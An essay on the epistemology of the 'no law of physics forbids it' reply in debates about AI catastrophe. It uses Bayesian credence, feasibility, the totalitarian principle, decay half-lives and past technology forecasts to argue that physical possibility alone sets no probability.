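# "No Law of Physics Forbids It" as an Argument for Taking AI Catastrophe Seriously

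## The argument from physical possibility

People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often make claims about machines nobody has built. When critics dismiss these machines as science fiction, a common reply is that nothing in physics rules them out. Physicists, AI researchers and technology writers have used this argument to defend several different claims about the future.

The argument usually comes up when a skeptic dismisses as science fiction the idea that an AI system might one day outthink every human being and take control. The proponent replies that no law of physics forbids it. The skeptic can rarely name such a law, and either drops the matter or changes the objection. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, addresses the science-fiction complaint right after defining its subject. *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in The Independent by Hawking and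 three fellow scientists, includes both the complaint and the reply.

Written out in full, with X standing for whatever claim is in dispute, the reply is an argument with a premise missing:

- Premise: no law of physics forbids X.
- Unstated premise: whatever no law of physics forbids deserves serious credence.
- Conclusion: X deserves serious credence.

In philosophy, a person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is. A credence is serious when it is high enough to change what a careful person would do, and one percent is a good enough threshold here. The possibility argument is the step from the premise to the conclusion.

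Anyone who accepts both premises of the argument has to accept its conclusion, but the unstated premise is hard to believe as a general rule. No law of physics forbids a town of five thousand people on the floor of the Pacific by next Christmas, yet nobody gives that any significant credence. A proponent who sees this problem will want to replace the unstated premise with a narrower connecting premise, a further fact about X that makes it probable as well as physically possible. Different claims about AI need different connecting premises.

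### Three uses of the same reply

The most modest use of the reply is to rebut someone who said that X is impossible. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2017) reports the view of Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, that "it will be the laws of physics that prevent dystopian predictions from coming true". Some AI researchers have come close to the same position. A report from AI100, a body that assesses the state of the field, found "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Hawking's three co-authors, objects that the report gives no evidence for this. He also asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

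The reply is sound against claims of this kind if its premise is true, since anyone who says physics rules X out is mistaken if it does not. But confirming the premise takes more work than the quick reply suggests, because failing to think of a law that X would break is not the same as checking that there is none. It also matters which X the skeptic had in mind. The headline over Windsor's remark mentions the end of Moore's law, the long run of ever denser and cheaper computer chips. Physics does limit how small a silicon transistor can get, but that limit applies to one way of building computers. A proponent can accept it without conceding that physics forbids superhuman machines.

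The reply does somewhat more when it removes one reason for dismissing X. Many people who have never claimed that X is impossible still feel that it must break some rule, and so they give it no thought. *We'd Lose*, a page of resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this worry among the questions the book takes up, asking whether the writers are imagining impossible technology, given that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Someone whose doubt rests on that feeling should give up the doubt on learning that physics permits the technology.

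Most people have several doubts at once, however. They may suspect that nobody will pay for the technology, that it is centuries away, or that the engineering will prove too hard, and the appeal to physics is no answer to any of these. Careful proponents recognize this. After answering "impossible", Russell treats "too far off to worry about" as a separate objection and answers it on other grounds. That objection is the one behind the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. The physicist Max Tegmark, another of Hawking's co-authors, makes the same separation in the 80,000 Hours interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. He says that machines smarter than people are of course possible, and that the question is then how long people will take to work out how to build them.

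The ambitious job is to support serious credence by moving from "physics permits X" to "X is likely enough to plan for". Whether the possibility argument can do this is contested. Few informed proponents rest their whole case on it in print. Russell and Tegmark both offer further arguments. Even Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a skeptical talk, sets out the case for alarm as a list of premises, with the absence of any physical cap on intelligence supporting one of them. The inference is easier to make in conversation. A listener who has just lost the objection "impossible" feels that the scenario has become more likely, and neither party asks how much more. Because the proponent uses the same few words for all three jobs, rebutting the skeptic can look like showing that X is likely.

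### Logical possibility, physical possibility and feasibility

Part of the trouble is that "possible" and "cannot" have several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) includes among its examples that nothing can travel faster than light and that one cannot get from London to New York in less than one hour. The first is true because of a law of nature, and the second because nobody has built a fast enough plane. A skeptic who says that an AI system cannot take over the world may mean either kind of impossibility. The reply that no law of physics forbids it answers only a skeptic who meant the first kind.

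*The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007) gives philosophers' standard definitions of the wider kinds of possibility. A thing is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Nobody has a complete list of the laws of nature, so in practice "physically possible" means consistent with the known laws of physics, whether or not anyone could bring the thing about.

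A city on the sea floor is logically possible because its description contains no contradiction, unlike that of a city wholly on the sea floor and wholly on a mountain at the same moment. It is also physically possible. The pressure four kilometres down is roughly four hundred times the air pressure at sea level, but a strong enough hull can withstand it, and crewed research submarines have gone deeper. If the plan included a telephone line that carried signals to Tokyo faster than light, it would be physically impossible but still logically possible.

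Feasibility is stricter than physical possibility because it requires that a specified agent be able to bring something about with given resources by a given date. *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, defines it roughly as what "we could actually bring about". A later definition by Lawford-Smith, reported by Silva, requires an agent at a particular time whose action at that time would result in the outcome. In *The feasibility issue*, Nicholas Southwood points out that it is not feasible for him to eradicate poverty single-handedly, although neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. He and Geoffrey Brennan had earlier proposed that a result is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed on trying.

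Whether a city on the sea floor is feasible depends on who would build it and by when. According to The Maritime Executive's *Japanese Company Designs Underwater Spiral City* (2014), the construction firm Shimizu had designed an underwater colony for 5,000 people. It expected to have the technology by 2030 and to need another five years and 3 trillion yen, then about 25 billion dollars, to build it. But as the South China Morning Post described the plan, the homes, offices and hotels would be just beneath the surface, in a floating sphere 500 metres across. A 15-kilometre spiral path would run from the sphere down to the sea bed, three to four kilometres below.

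People can check a claim in that form against facts. Marine Technology News' *DEEP Installs Pilot Subsea Habitat in Florida Keys* (2026) reports on a much smaller project that did reach the sea bed. A company called DEEP had installed a habitat 17 metres down, for crews of up to four on missions of five days or more, and was still testing it. Anyone judging whether Shimizu could finish by 2035 would start from figures like these and would probably be doubtful. The judgement may change if the date is 2235, or if a group of rich governments replaces Shimizu. A fishing village spending its own savings surely could not do it. Whether the project is physically possible does not depend on the builder or the deadline, so physical possibility cannot settle any of these cases.

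Southwood also mentions that feasibility seems to come in degrees, whereas the wider kinds of possibility are a matter of yes or no. For example, it is more feasible for a government to close a detention centre this year than to close it this week.

Mallozzi and colleagues describe nested kinds of possibility, in which whatever is practically possible for someone is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible. So if physics forbids something, no agent can ever do it. Anything that has been done must be physically possible, so the habitat off Florida proves that physics allows people to live for a few days at 17 metres. The possibility argument needs the reverse inference, from what physics allows to what a particular agent may well do, and the nesting does not support it.

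The argument's wording tends to obscure the difference between physical possibility and feasibility. Tegmark told the *Guardian*, in a remark that MIT News relays, that there is "no law of physics that says we can't build machines more intelligent than us". His reason, that intelligence is information processing by elementary particles moving around, concerns only matter. But "we" and "build" refer to people doing something, so a listener may well hear a claim that building such machines is feasible, with no date given.

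Something can also be feasible but improbable. It is perfectly feasible for Southwood to do a chicken-dance in front of his boss, but he is virtually certain that he won't. Similarly, a firm may be able to build an underwater city but never start.

"Possible" can also mean that a person's evidence leaves something open, as in "for all we know, it's possible". A city of five thousand on the floor of the English Channel would break no law of physics, but the evidence rules it out, because ferry crews, fishing crews and cable surveyors would have found it by now. When a proponent says that a catastrophe is possible, the listener has to work out whether this means that physics permits it or that the evidence leaves it open. Even a scenario that the evidence leaves open may be very improbable.

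### Credence and prior

The probabilities in this discussion are credences, or degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the central idea of that field is that beliefs come in different strengths and that people ought to adjust the strength as evidence comes in. Credences range from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 would think 70 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains.

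A prior is a person's credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account. Which credence counts as the prior depends on the evidence. For example, a person's credence in rain this morning is their prior for the noon forecast, and their credence after hearing the forecast is their prior for looking at the sky.

We can use these two terms to describe how news about physics changes a credence. Suppose Anna is 80 percent sure that no law of physics forbids a city on the deep sea floor. If no law forbids it, she thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that somebody will build one by 2100; if a law does, the chance is zero. Her prior that such a city will exist by 2100 is therefore 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.4 percent. Ben is also 80 percent sure that physics allows the city, but he thinks that if it does, the chance is 20 percent, so his prior is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. If a physicist then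 persuades them both that no law forbids the city, Anna moves to 0.5 percent and Ben to 20 percent.

The news multiplied both priors by 1.25, which is one divided by the 0.8 probability they had first given to physical possibility. Anna is still below the one-percent line, and Ben was well above it before the physicist spoke. The whole difference between Anna's 0.5 percent and Ben's 20 percent comes from their beliefs about money, demand and engineering. Someone who had never doubted the physics would have had no reason to change their estimate.

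### The claims about AI

Proponents have applied the argument to three claims in particular, and the agent differs from one to the next.

For superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, proponents argue that no law of physics makes the human brain the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. Human researchers and the companies that employ them would have to find a better one. For molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects by placing molecules or atoms one at a time, proponents argue that such placement breaks no physical law, usually with the engineer Eric Drexler's designs in mind. Either human engineers or a superintelligence that succeeds where they did not would have to build the machines. For rapid takeover, in which an AI system gains control of human affairs before anyone can organise a response, proponents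 argue that no law of physics protects human institutions from a much more capable opponent. The AI system itself would have to carry out the takeover while people tried to stop it.

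## Why absence of conflict with physics sets no probability

Anna and Ben disagreed about the city on the sea floor, but each multiplied their credence by 1.25 when the physicist told them that no law of physics forbids it. The same calculation works for any claim, and the increase is usually small.

### What the news is worth

Let X be the claim in dispute, such as "there will be a city on the deep-sea floor by 2100", and let K be the claim that X is physically possible. P(X) is a person's credence in X, and P(X given K) is the credence they should have in X after learning K.

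The standard rule for taking in evidence is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks into steps. The person first drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out. They then scale up what remains by a common factor, so that their credences again add up to 1. The surviving possibilities used to add up to P(K), so the factor is 1 divided by P(K):

P(X given K) = P(X and K) / P(K)

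Nothing that the laws of nature forbid can happen, so X can be true only if K is true. (This assumes that the known laws are right where they bear on X.) "X and K" is therefore the same claim as X, and the formula becomes shorter:

P(X given K) = P(X) / P(K)

Suppose someone's credence in X is 1 percent, and let K be the claim that no law of physics forbids X. If they thought K was 50 percent likely, learning K doubles their credence in X to 2 percent. If they were already 95 percent sure of K, learning it raises their credence in X to 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1.05 percent.

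Most people in these arguments are closer to the second case. Even the skeptical Idle Words talk describes the premise that the mind arises from ordinary physics as easy for most of us to accept.

Even the listener who starts at 50 percent on K doubles their credence in X only if they become certain of K. In conversation they rarely have grounds for certainty, since they have learned only that a skeptic couldn't name a law. If this moves them from 50 to 80 percent on K, their credence in X rises to 0.8 × 2 percent, or 1.6 percent.

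A listener can learn something from being told that no law of physics forbids AI catastrophe, even though the laws were already in the textbooks, because people learn by working out what their existing knowledge implies. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This made him more confident in his theory, and rightly so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who calculates that a hull can withstand the pressure at four kilometres learns something in the same way.

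### When the news matters a great deal

The formula also shows when refuting "impossible" should change a person's mind. The smaller P(K) was, the larger the factor.

Carla is 95 percent sure that human thought depends on something no machine could have. If she is wrong, she thinks researchers have a 60 percent chance of building a superintelligence this century. She therefore puts the overall chance at 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent. If someone convinces her that a machine could think, her estimate rises to 60 percent. Nearly all of her doubt came from thinking superintelligence impossible, so she has little reason left to dismiss the claim that researchers will build one.

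Some real people have doubts like Carla's. *Idle Words* mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that something extra happens in the brain at a quantum level, and religious people who think a brain needs a soul. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the views that intelligence has a ceiling at around the human level and that some part of human thought, such as creativity or consciousness, is beyond our ability to understand and so to build. Refuting these views would be important, but repeating that no known law forbids thinking machines won't do it, at least for Penrose, who suspects that the usual physical account of the brain leaves something out.

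As with Anna and Ben, the same increase can leave two people far apart. David is as sure as Carla that machines can't think, but he gives superintelligence this century only a 0.5 percent chance even if they could, because he thinks the engineering is so hard. Convincing him that machines can think also raises his credence in superintelligence this century twentyfold, from 0.025 percent to 0.5 percent. The *Taxonomy* has a separate heading, "when-skeptics", for people who think superintelligence is very far away.

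A skeptic who has always rejected X as impossible may not have a figure like Carla's 60 percent, because they never needed to ask how likely X would be if physics allowed it. Once they lose that objection, they have to make the estimate from scratch, and the proponent's argument gives them no basis for it.

### No minimum credence

A proponent might say that anything physically possible deserves some minimum credence, whatever the listener's prior. Suppose the minimum is 5 percent. Credences in claims that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at most twenty such claims can have 5 percent each.

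If every claim that physics permits had a probability of at least 5 percent, the probabilities of competing claims could add up to more than 100 percent. For example, the first city on the deep-sea floor could open in any year from 2051 to 2071. No law of physics forbids any of these 21 dates and only one can be right, yet at 5 percent each they add up to 105 percent. Lowering the minimum to 1 percent leads to the same problem with a list of more than a hundred years.

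The blog post *cardinality and bayesian regularity* (2012) notes that if there are too many mutually exclusive alternatives to number even in an infinite list, at least one must have probability zero. At most twenty alternatives can have a probability of 5 percent or more, at most a hundred can have 1 percent or more, and at most a million can have a millionth or more. As this series continues to smaller probabilities, every alternative with a probability above zero appears in one of these finite lists. Joining the lists gives a single numbered list, and any alternative not on it has probability zero.

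The proponent could restrict the minimum to scenarios worth discussing, but would then need a way to identify them. Physics can't provide one, because the unlikely dates are as consistent with the laws of physics as the likely ones.

### Counting the outcomes

It also seems wrong to turn a bare possibility into a 50 percent chance on the grounds that the city either gets built or it doesn't. One sign of this is that no law of physics forbids a 2100 without a city on the sea floor. If being physically possible were a reason to give the city a high probability, it would be an equally good reason to give a high probability to there being no city, and the two can't both be above 50 percent.

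The even split relies on the principle of indifference, under which two claims get the same credence if the evidence supports neither more than the other. The principle works well for a die with six similar faces, where each face gets one sixth. But it can give conflicting answers when there is more than one way to list the outcomes. If the list is "built" and "not built", the credence that the city will be built is one half. If the list is "a government builds it", "a company builds it" and "nobody builds it", that credence rises to two thirds, even though the evidence is the same.

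The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a geometrical example, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. We know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long, and we want to know how confident to be that they are between 1 and 2 centimetres. If we treat equal intervals of length as equally likely, the answer is one third. If we treat equal intervals of area as equally likely, the answer is one fifth, because the area lies between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and sides between 1 and 2 centimetres give an area between 1 and 4.

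Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the mistake is in the judgements people feed into it. On his view the evidence can't be balanced both among the lengths and among the areas, so at least one of those judgements is wrong. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes defended it by looking for symmetries that survive a change of units. Their method gives an answer of one half for the square, whether it is described by length or by area.

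Neither reply helps the possibility argument. If White is right, a person needs grounds for thinking that the evidence treats two outcomes alike before giving them equal odds. The shape of a die provides such grounds. Physics permits both a world with a sea-floor city and a world without one, but that doesn't show the evidence treats them alike, because physics also permits a die with a lead weight hidden under one face.

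### Credences above zero

Many philosophers accept a weaker rule called regularity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, any credence a person has in a logically consistent claim ought to be greater than 0. Statisticians call a similar rule Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, examines the main arguments for regularity. One, from David Lewis, is that a person who violates regularity would stubbornly refuse to believe some claims whatever the evidence. The formula above shows why, since P(X) divided by P(K) is zero if P(X) is zero, and the same goes for any later evidence that had a nonzero probability beforehand.

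This is a reason to avoid zero, and any positive number avoids it. Dennis Lindley, the statistician who named Cromwell's rule, said that a person should leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, and that one in a million would do. Suppose astronauts come back with cheese samples, and that such samples are ten million times as likely if the moon is made of cheese as they are if it isn't. The odds go from one in a million to about ten to one in favour. Lindley's figure is high enough to let evidence do its work, but it is also ten thousand times smaller than one percent. (Whether a credence that small could justify action when the stakes are high enough is a separate question.)

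Regularity also has little to do with physics. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), another blog post, deliberately leaves open which kind of possibility the rule covers. If it covers logical possibility, then even the faster-than-light telephone line to Tokyo should get a credence above zero. X should then have had a credence above zero before anyone checked the physics, so learning K adds nothing under this rule.

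Philosophers dispute even regularity, the principle that every possible claim deserves a credence above zero. Someone who has no idea how biased a coin is might spread their credence evenly over every possible chance of heads, from 0 to 1. Their credence that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is then 0.2, the length of that interval. Their credence that it is exactly 0.5 is zero, the length of a single point, although the coin may well be fair. Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Easwaran replies that such numbers have too much structure to represent anyone's actual credences, and that some definitions of conditional probability let a person raise a credence from zero. A possible claim may therefore deserve only an infinitesimal credence if Lewis and Skyrms are right, or a credence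 of zero if Easwaran is.

### "Everything not forbidden is compulsory"

Some physicists seem to endorse a much stronger form of the possibility argument. A popular maxim in physics, often called the totalitarian principle, is that whatever the laws don't forbid must happen. Physicists usually credit it to Murray Gell-Mann.

*Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (Kragh 2019) traces the principle's history and concludes that Gell-Mann's authorship is essentially a myth. In a 1956 footnote, Gell-Mann wrote that among certain families of particles, any process that no conservation law forbids "actually does take place with appreciable probability". He was writing about one group of interactions and called the assumption somewhat dangerous, because some undiscovered law might forbid a process that seemed allowed. The well-known wording appears in T. H. White's 1958 novel *The Once and Future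 King*, on a notice over the tunnels of an ant colony. The physicist Kenneth Ford later gave a general version, in which an event that no law prohibits is bound to occur "with some degree of probability".

Ford's phrase leaves the degree open, and radioactive decay shows how widely it can vary. In alpha decay, an atomic nucleus throws out a small cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The half-life of a kind of atom is the time in which half of any large sample decays. The laws of physics permit alpha decay in each of these four kinds of atom:

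| Atom | Energy released (MeV) | Half-life | Chance that a given atom decays within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polonium-212 | 8.95 | 295 billionths of a second | practically certain |
| Uranium-238 | 4.27 | 4.47 billion years | about 1 in 6 billion |
| Bismuth-209 | 3.14 | 2 × 10¹⁹ years | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Lead-208 | 0.52 | 10¹²¹ to 10¹³³ years (calculated) | less than 1 in 10¹²¹ |

The polonium half-life comes from *The half-life of 212Po* (Belli, Bernabei and colleagues, 2021), and the bismuth half-life from *First measurement of the partial widths of 209Bi decay to the ground* (Beeman, Biassoni and colleagues, 2011). The energies and the other two half-lives come from a review, *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (Belli, Bernabei and colleagues, 2019). The chances in the last column follow from the half-lives.

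Polonium-212 releases less than three times as much energy in alpha decay as bismuth-209, but its half-life is about 2 × 10³³ times shorter. George Gamow, and separately Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, explained this in 1928. An energy barrier surrounds the nucleus, which an alpha particle could never get through in classical physics but has a small chance of tunnelling through in quantum mechanics. That chance rises exponentially with the particle's energy, so modest differences in energy produce enormous differences in half-life.

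Physicists therefore calculate the probability of a decay from the energy and the barrier. A person who knew only that the decay was permitted couldn't tell whether it would take a microsecond or many times the age of the universe. Slow decays are hard to detect, even for specialists. Researchers began looking for bismuth's decay in 1949, and in the early 1950s two experiments claimed to have found it, with half-lives about a hundred times too short. The first real detection came in 2003.

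The laws of physics allow lead-208 to decay, but nobody has ever seen it happen, and for practical purposes it never does. If every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰ of them, had been lead-208 since the Big Bang, the expected number of decays so far would be about 10⁻³¹, even with the shortest calculated half-life.

Physicists have found the maxim useful mainly in reverse, when the absence of an expected process suggests that some law forbids it. Around 1960 theorists expected about one in ten thousand muons, heavier relatives of the electron, to decay into an electron and a photon, since no known conservation law forbade it. When experimenters saw no such decays, physicists concluded that an unknown law must forbid them, which helped lead to the discovery of a second kind of neutrino. The inference was reasonable because theorists had calculated how often the decay should occur.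 Without that figure, seeing none would have told them little.

The maxim has been less reliable as a guide to what exists. In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics allows isolated magnetic poles and wrote that one would be surprised if nature had made no use of them. Physicists have still not found any. Kragh concludes that many permitted things don't exist, at least in our universe, and that physicists rarely take the maxim seriously as a scientific principle.

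A more careful version comes from the philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that consistent chance events of a *repetitive* kind are likely to occur in the long run. A gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, each of which could decay in any given second, and around 12,000 do so every second. Building the first city on the sea floor is not repetitive in this way, and neither is the first takeover by an AI system. There is only one history, it contains a limited number of attempts, and nobody has measured the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

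### Vague claims

Some claims pass the physics test because they are too vague to check. "Large numbers of people will one day live under the sea" gives no depth, design or building material, so a physicist has nothing to calculate. If we add that the residents will live four kilometres down and look out through flat windows ten metres wide and one centimetre thick, an engineer can show that the glass would break.

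A vague claim covers many specific versions, and it is physically possible if physics permits just one of them. Almost anyone would expect physics to permit at least one, so P(K) is close to 1 and learning K barely changes their credence. Credence rises more when a claim passes a test it had a real chance of failing. General relativity entailed that the Sun would deflect starlight, and observations during the 1919 eclipse surprised physicists and greatly increased confidence in the theory. Likewise, if a listener gave a detailed design only a 20 percent chance of surviving a check by physicists and it survives, their credence that someone will build it should rise fivefold.

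A broad claim is at least as probable as any narrower version of it, because it is true if any version is true. But a proponent may show that the broad claim is physically possible and leave the listener worried about a narrow version that hasn't been shown to be possible. For example, "superintelligence" can mean a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which may well be physically possible. People can also take it to mean a machine that looks at one photograph of a city and works out what every resident will do next week, but the photograph doesn't contain that information.

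AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises a similar problem with the claim that advanced AI systems will be "goal-directed". Economic pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in some sense, since customers want software that gets things done. But it is unclear whether systems that are goal-directed in that sense would have a zealous drive to control the universe. A proponent who gives evidence for the first kind of goal-directedness and warns about such a drive still has to show that one leads to the other.

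## The premises that lead from possible to likely

Something can be physically possible and still be extremely unlikely, so a proponent who wants people to take X seriously has to add a premise that connects possibility to probability. Most proponents look for one in nature, the history of invention, a general theory of technology, or the number of ways X could come about.

### Existence proofs

In debates about technology, an existence proof is something in nature that already does what a proposed machine would do. The usual example is bird flight, which led inventors to spend centuries trying to build flying machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aircraft now carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can manage, at more than ten times the speed.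 Proponents likewise point to the human brain for thinking machines and, for machines that build with molecules, to the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions.

An existence proof is the best evidence that something is physically possible. Birds fly, so P(K) is 1 for heavier-than-air flight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, uses an existence proof to answer critics who said that nobody could build precisely with single atoms. The critics argued that an atom would stick to whatever was holding it, and that this problem was fundamental. Freitas and Merkle reply that if it were, no set of reactions could produce a useful range of precise molecular structures, but ribosomes produce them all the time.

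Natural examples can also supply numbers. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that every book ever written contained about 10¹⁵ bits in total. At 100 atoms per bit, they would fit in a cube of material about an eighth of a millimetre across. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores a bit in roughly fifty atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his cube with a modern two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element measures 0.6 millimetres a side and holds about 1/57 as many bits. Feynman's cube would therefore store bits roughly six thousand times as densely as the card. His lecture was far-sighted, coming six years before Gordon Moore proposed his law, but after more than sixty years of heavy investment in smaller electronics, no memory card on sale is as dense as the DNA in a bacterium.

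X is usually a claim that engineers will do something by some date, and a P(K) of 1 doesn't settle whether they will. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, and engineers achieved it in a bomb in 1952, but no power station sells electricity from fusion today. A Harvard group has got only as far as copying the ribosome. According to the Foresight Institute's *Synthetic ribosomes may prove useful tool for nanotechnology*, the group assembled synthetic ribosomes and used them to make luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow. By then, biologists had known about ribosomes for around half a century.

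Proponents often argue that machines could do better than a copy of nature's design, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect this. Natural selection produces some poor designs because it can only modify what already exists, and each modification has to be useful in itself. One nerve in the giraffe runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the aorta near the heart and climbs back up to the throat. It is about fifteen feet long, and the detour makes its signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to. The route made sense in fish, and evolution has never been able to start again. An engineer can start again, so what nature achieves is a lower bound on what physics allows. This shows that better designs are possible, but not that anyone can find and build them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that someone who spots the bad design can't necessarily build a better giraffe.

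How closely the natural example resembles the proposed technology also matters. Fish live four kilometres down, which proves that animals can live at that depth. But the inside of a fish is at the same pressure as the water around it, whereas people in a city there would need a hull that keeps the sea out. The fish are therefore no evidence that a hull 500 metres across would hold, or that anyone would pay for it.

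### The historical record

In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a general principle from the history of technology. When a task is concrete, physics permits it, and any method will count, they write, "there is often some way to succeed, even if the path isn't initially obvious".

The conditions are sensible. They exclude abolishing injustice, which isn't a concrete task, and building a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of thermodynamics. They also allow any method, which matters because most early designs for a new machine fail. In the seventeenth century people drew up many aircraft that could never have flown, but this showed only that those designs were bad. Building a city for five thousand people on the deep-sea floor meets all the conditions.

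Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that this is enough. When they discuss whether computer memory will ever reach Feynman's density, they write that physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it". They also grant that skeptics are often right to think a technology is further off than its most enthusiastic supporters believe. With those concessions, the principle supports a claim such as "somebody will probably manage this eventually", but not a claim about this century.

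Even "eventually" is hard to check against history. The principle has no deadline, so nobody can count its failures, because a machine that hasn't been built yet may still be built later. The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that skeptics have tended to be wrong when they said that some feat would never be achieved. If the feat is physically possible, a single success would refute the skeptic, but no amount of waiting would prove the skeptic right. A list of old claims of this kind will therefore contain only refuted and undecided ones, even if the skeptics were right nine times out of ten.

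Forecasts with a date avoid this problem. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It contains a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, went back over the list when the time was up. He asked eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast on a five-point scale:

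1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": what were they thinking?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, counted about 45 percent of the forecasts it evaluated as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

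Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion that success by 2000 was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of those estimates. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, on which each item had perhaps a 65 to 90 percent chance, but rejects it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener rated these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between about 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have given the items on the main list chances above 83 percent.

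Muehlhauser is cautious about how much to conclude. No one polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell how surprising the successes would have seemed. Many items were vague ("new techniques for keeping physically fit"), and the judges differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, though much of the book reads as if they were.

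A success rate of 45 percent is still far above the one-percent line for serious credence. It would strongly support the possibility argument if the list were a fair sample of everything that physics permits, but Kahn and Wiener chose the hundred things that informed people in 1967 thought most likely to succeed. They left out many other inventions that were equally consistent with physics, because nobody expected them soon. A proponent who knows only that physics permits X therefore can't use the record, which gives a reason to take X seriously only if X is the sort of thing that well-informed forecasters consider very likely by a given date, and even then a reason to cut their confidence by about half.

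The best and worst forecasts on the list are a further warning against treating something as likely just because physics permits it. Three of the four forecasts that the judges rated highest concerned computers and communications, including the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcasts straight from satellites to homes. Two of the four lowest concerned human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Bears and ground squirrels hibernate, so both forecasts had an existence proof of a sort. Another of the lowest four was the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining. The United States had already demonstrated the basic method in 1962, when it dug a crater about a hundred metres deep in the Nevada desert with a single nuclear explosion.

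Nuclear excavation failed because governments and the public judged that the fallout and the cost outweighed the benefit. The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), found similar cases elsewhere on Kahn and Wiener's list. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, he wrote, but people didn't want them. He also noted that there was no ocean mining and there were certainly no undersea colonies. In his view, someone in 1966 who projected the existing pace of change in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. The one large exception was electronics, where they would have expected too little. He suspected that progress in electronics had misled people about how fast the rest of the world changes.

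Kay's suspicion is a good explanation of why the historical premise sounds stronger than it is. People remember the aeroplane and the microchip because they use them, and have forgotten most of the other things that the same generation of forecasters promised. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) makes a similar criticism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from fields such as computing and biotechnology, where performance typically doubles every couple of years. One could object, he writes, that this is a "hand-picked portfolio of hot technologies". The world economy, whose growth reflects all useful inventions, takes roughly twenty years to double.

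This argument has less force against superintelligence than against the other claims about AI. Superintelligence would be a product of computing, the field where optimistic forecasts have the best record. Forecasts about machines that place atoms, or about how quickly an AI system could take control of human institutions, have no comparable record of success.

A forecaster's accuracy score also depends on who does the scoring. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 percent, while Kurzweil rated his own record far more favourably. Luu's complaints include "optimistic 'rounding up' of facts", which is easy to do when a forecast is loosely worded.

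### Clarke's first law

Yudkowsky and Soares end their account of the principle with Clarke's first law, named for the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

Both halves are about what is possible, so the law can at most bring P(K) close to 1. Anna's credence in the sea-floor city would still be only 0.5 percent.

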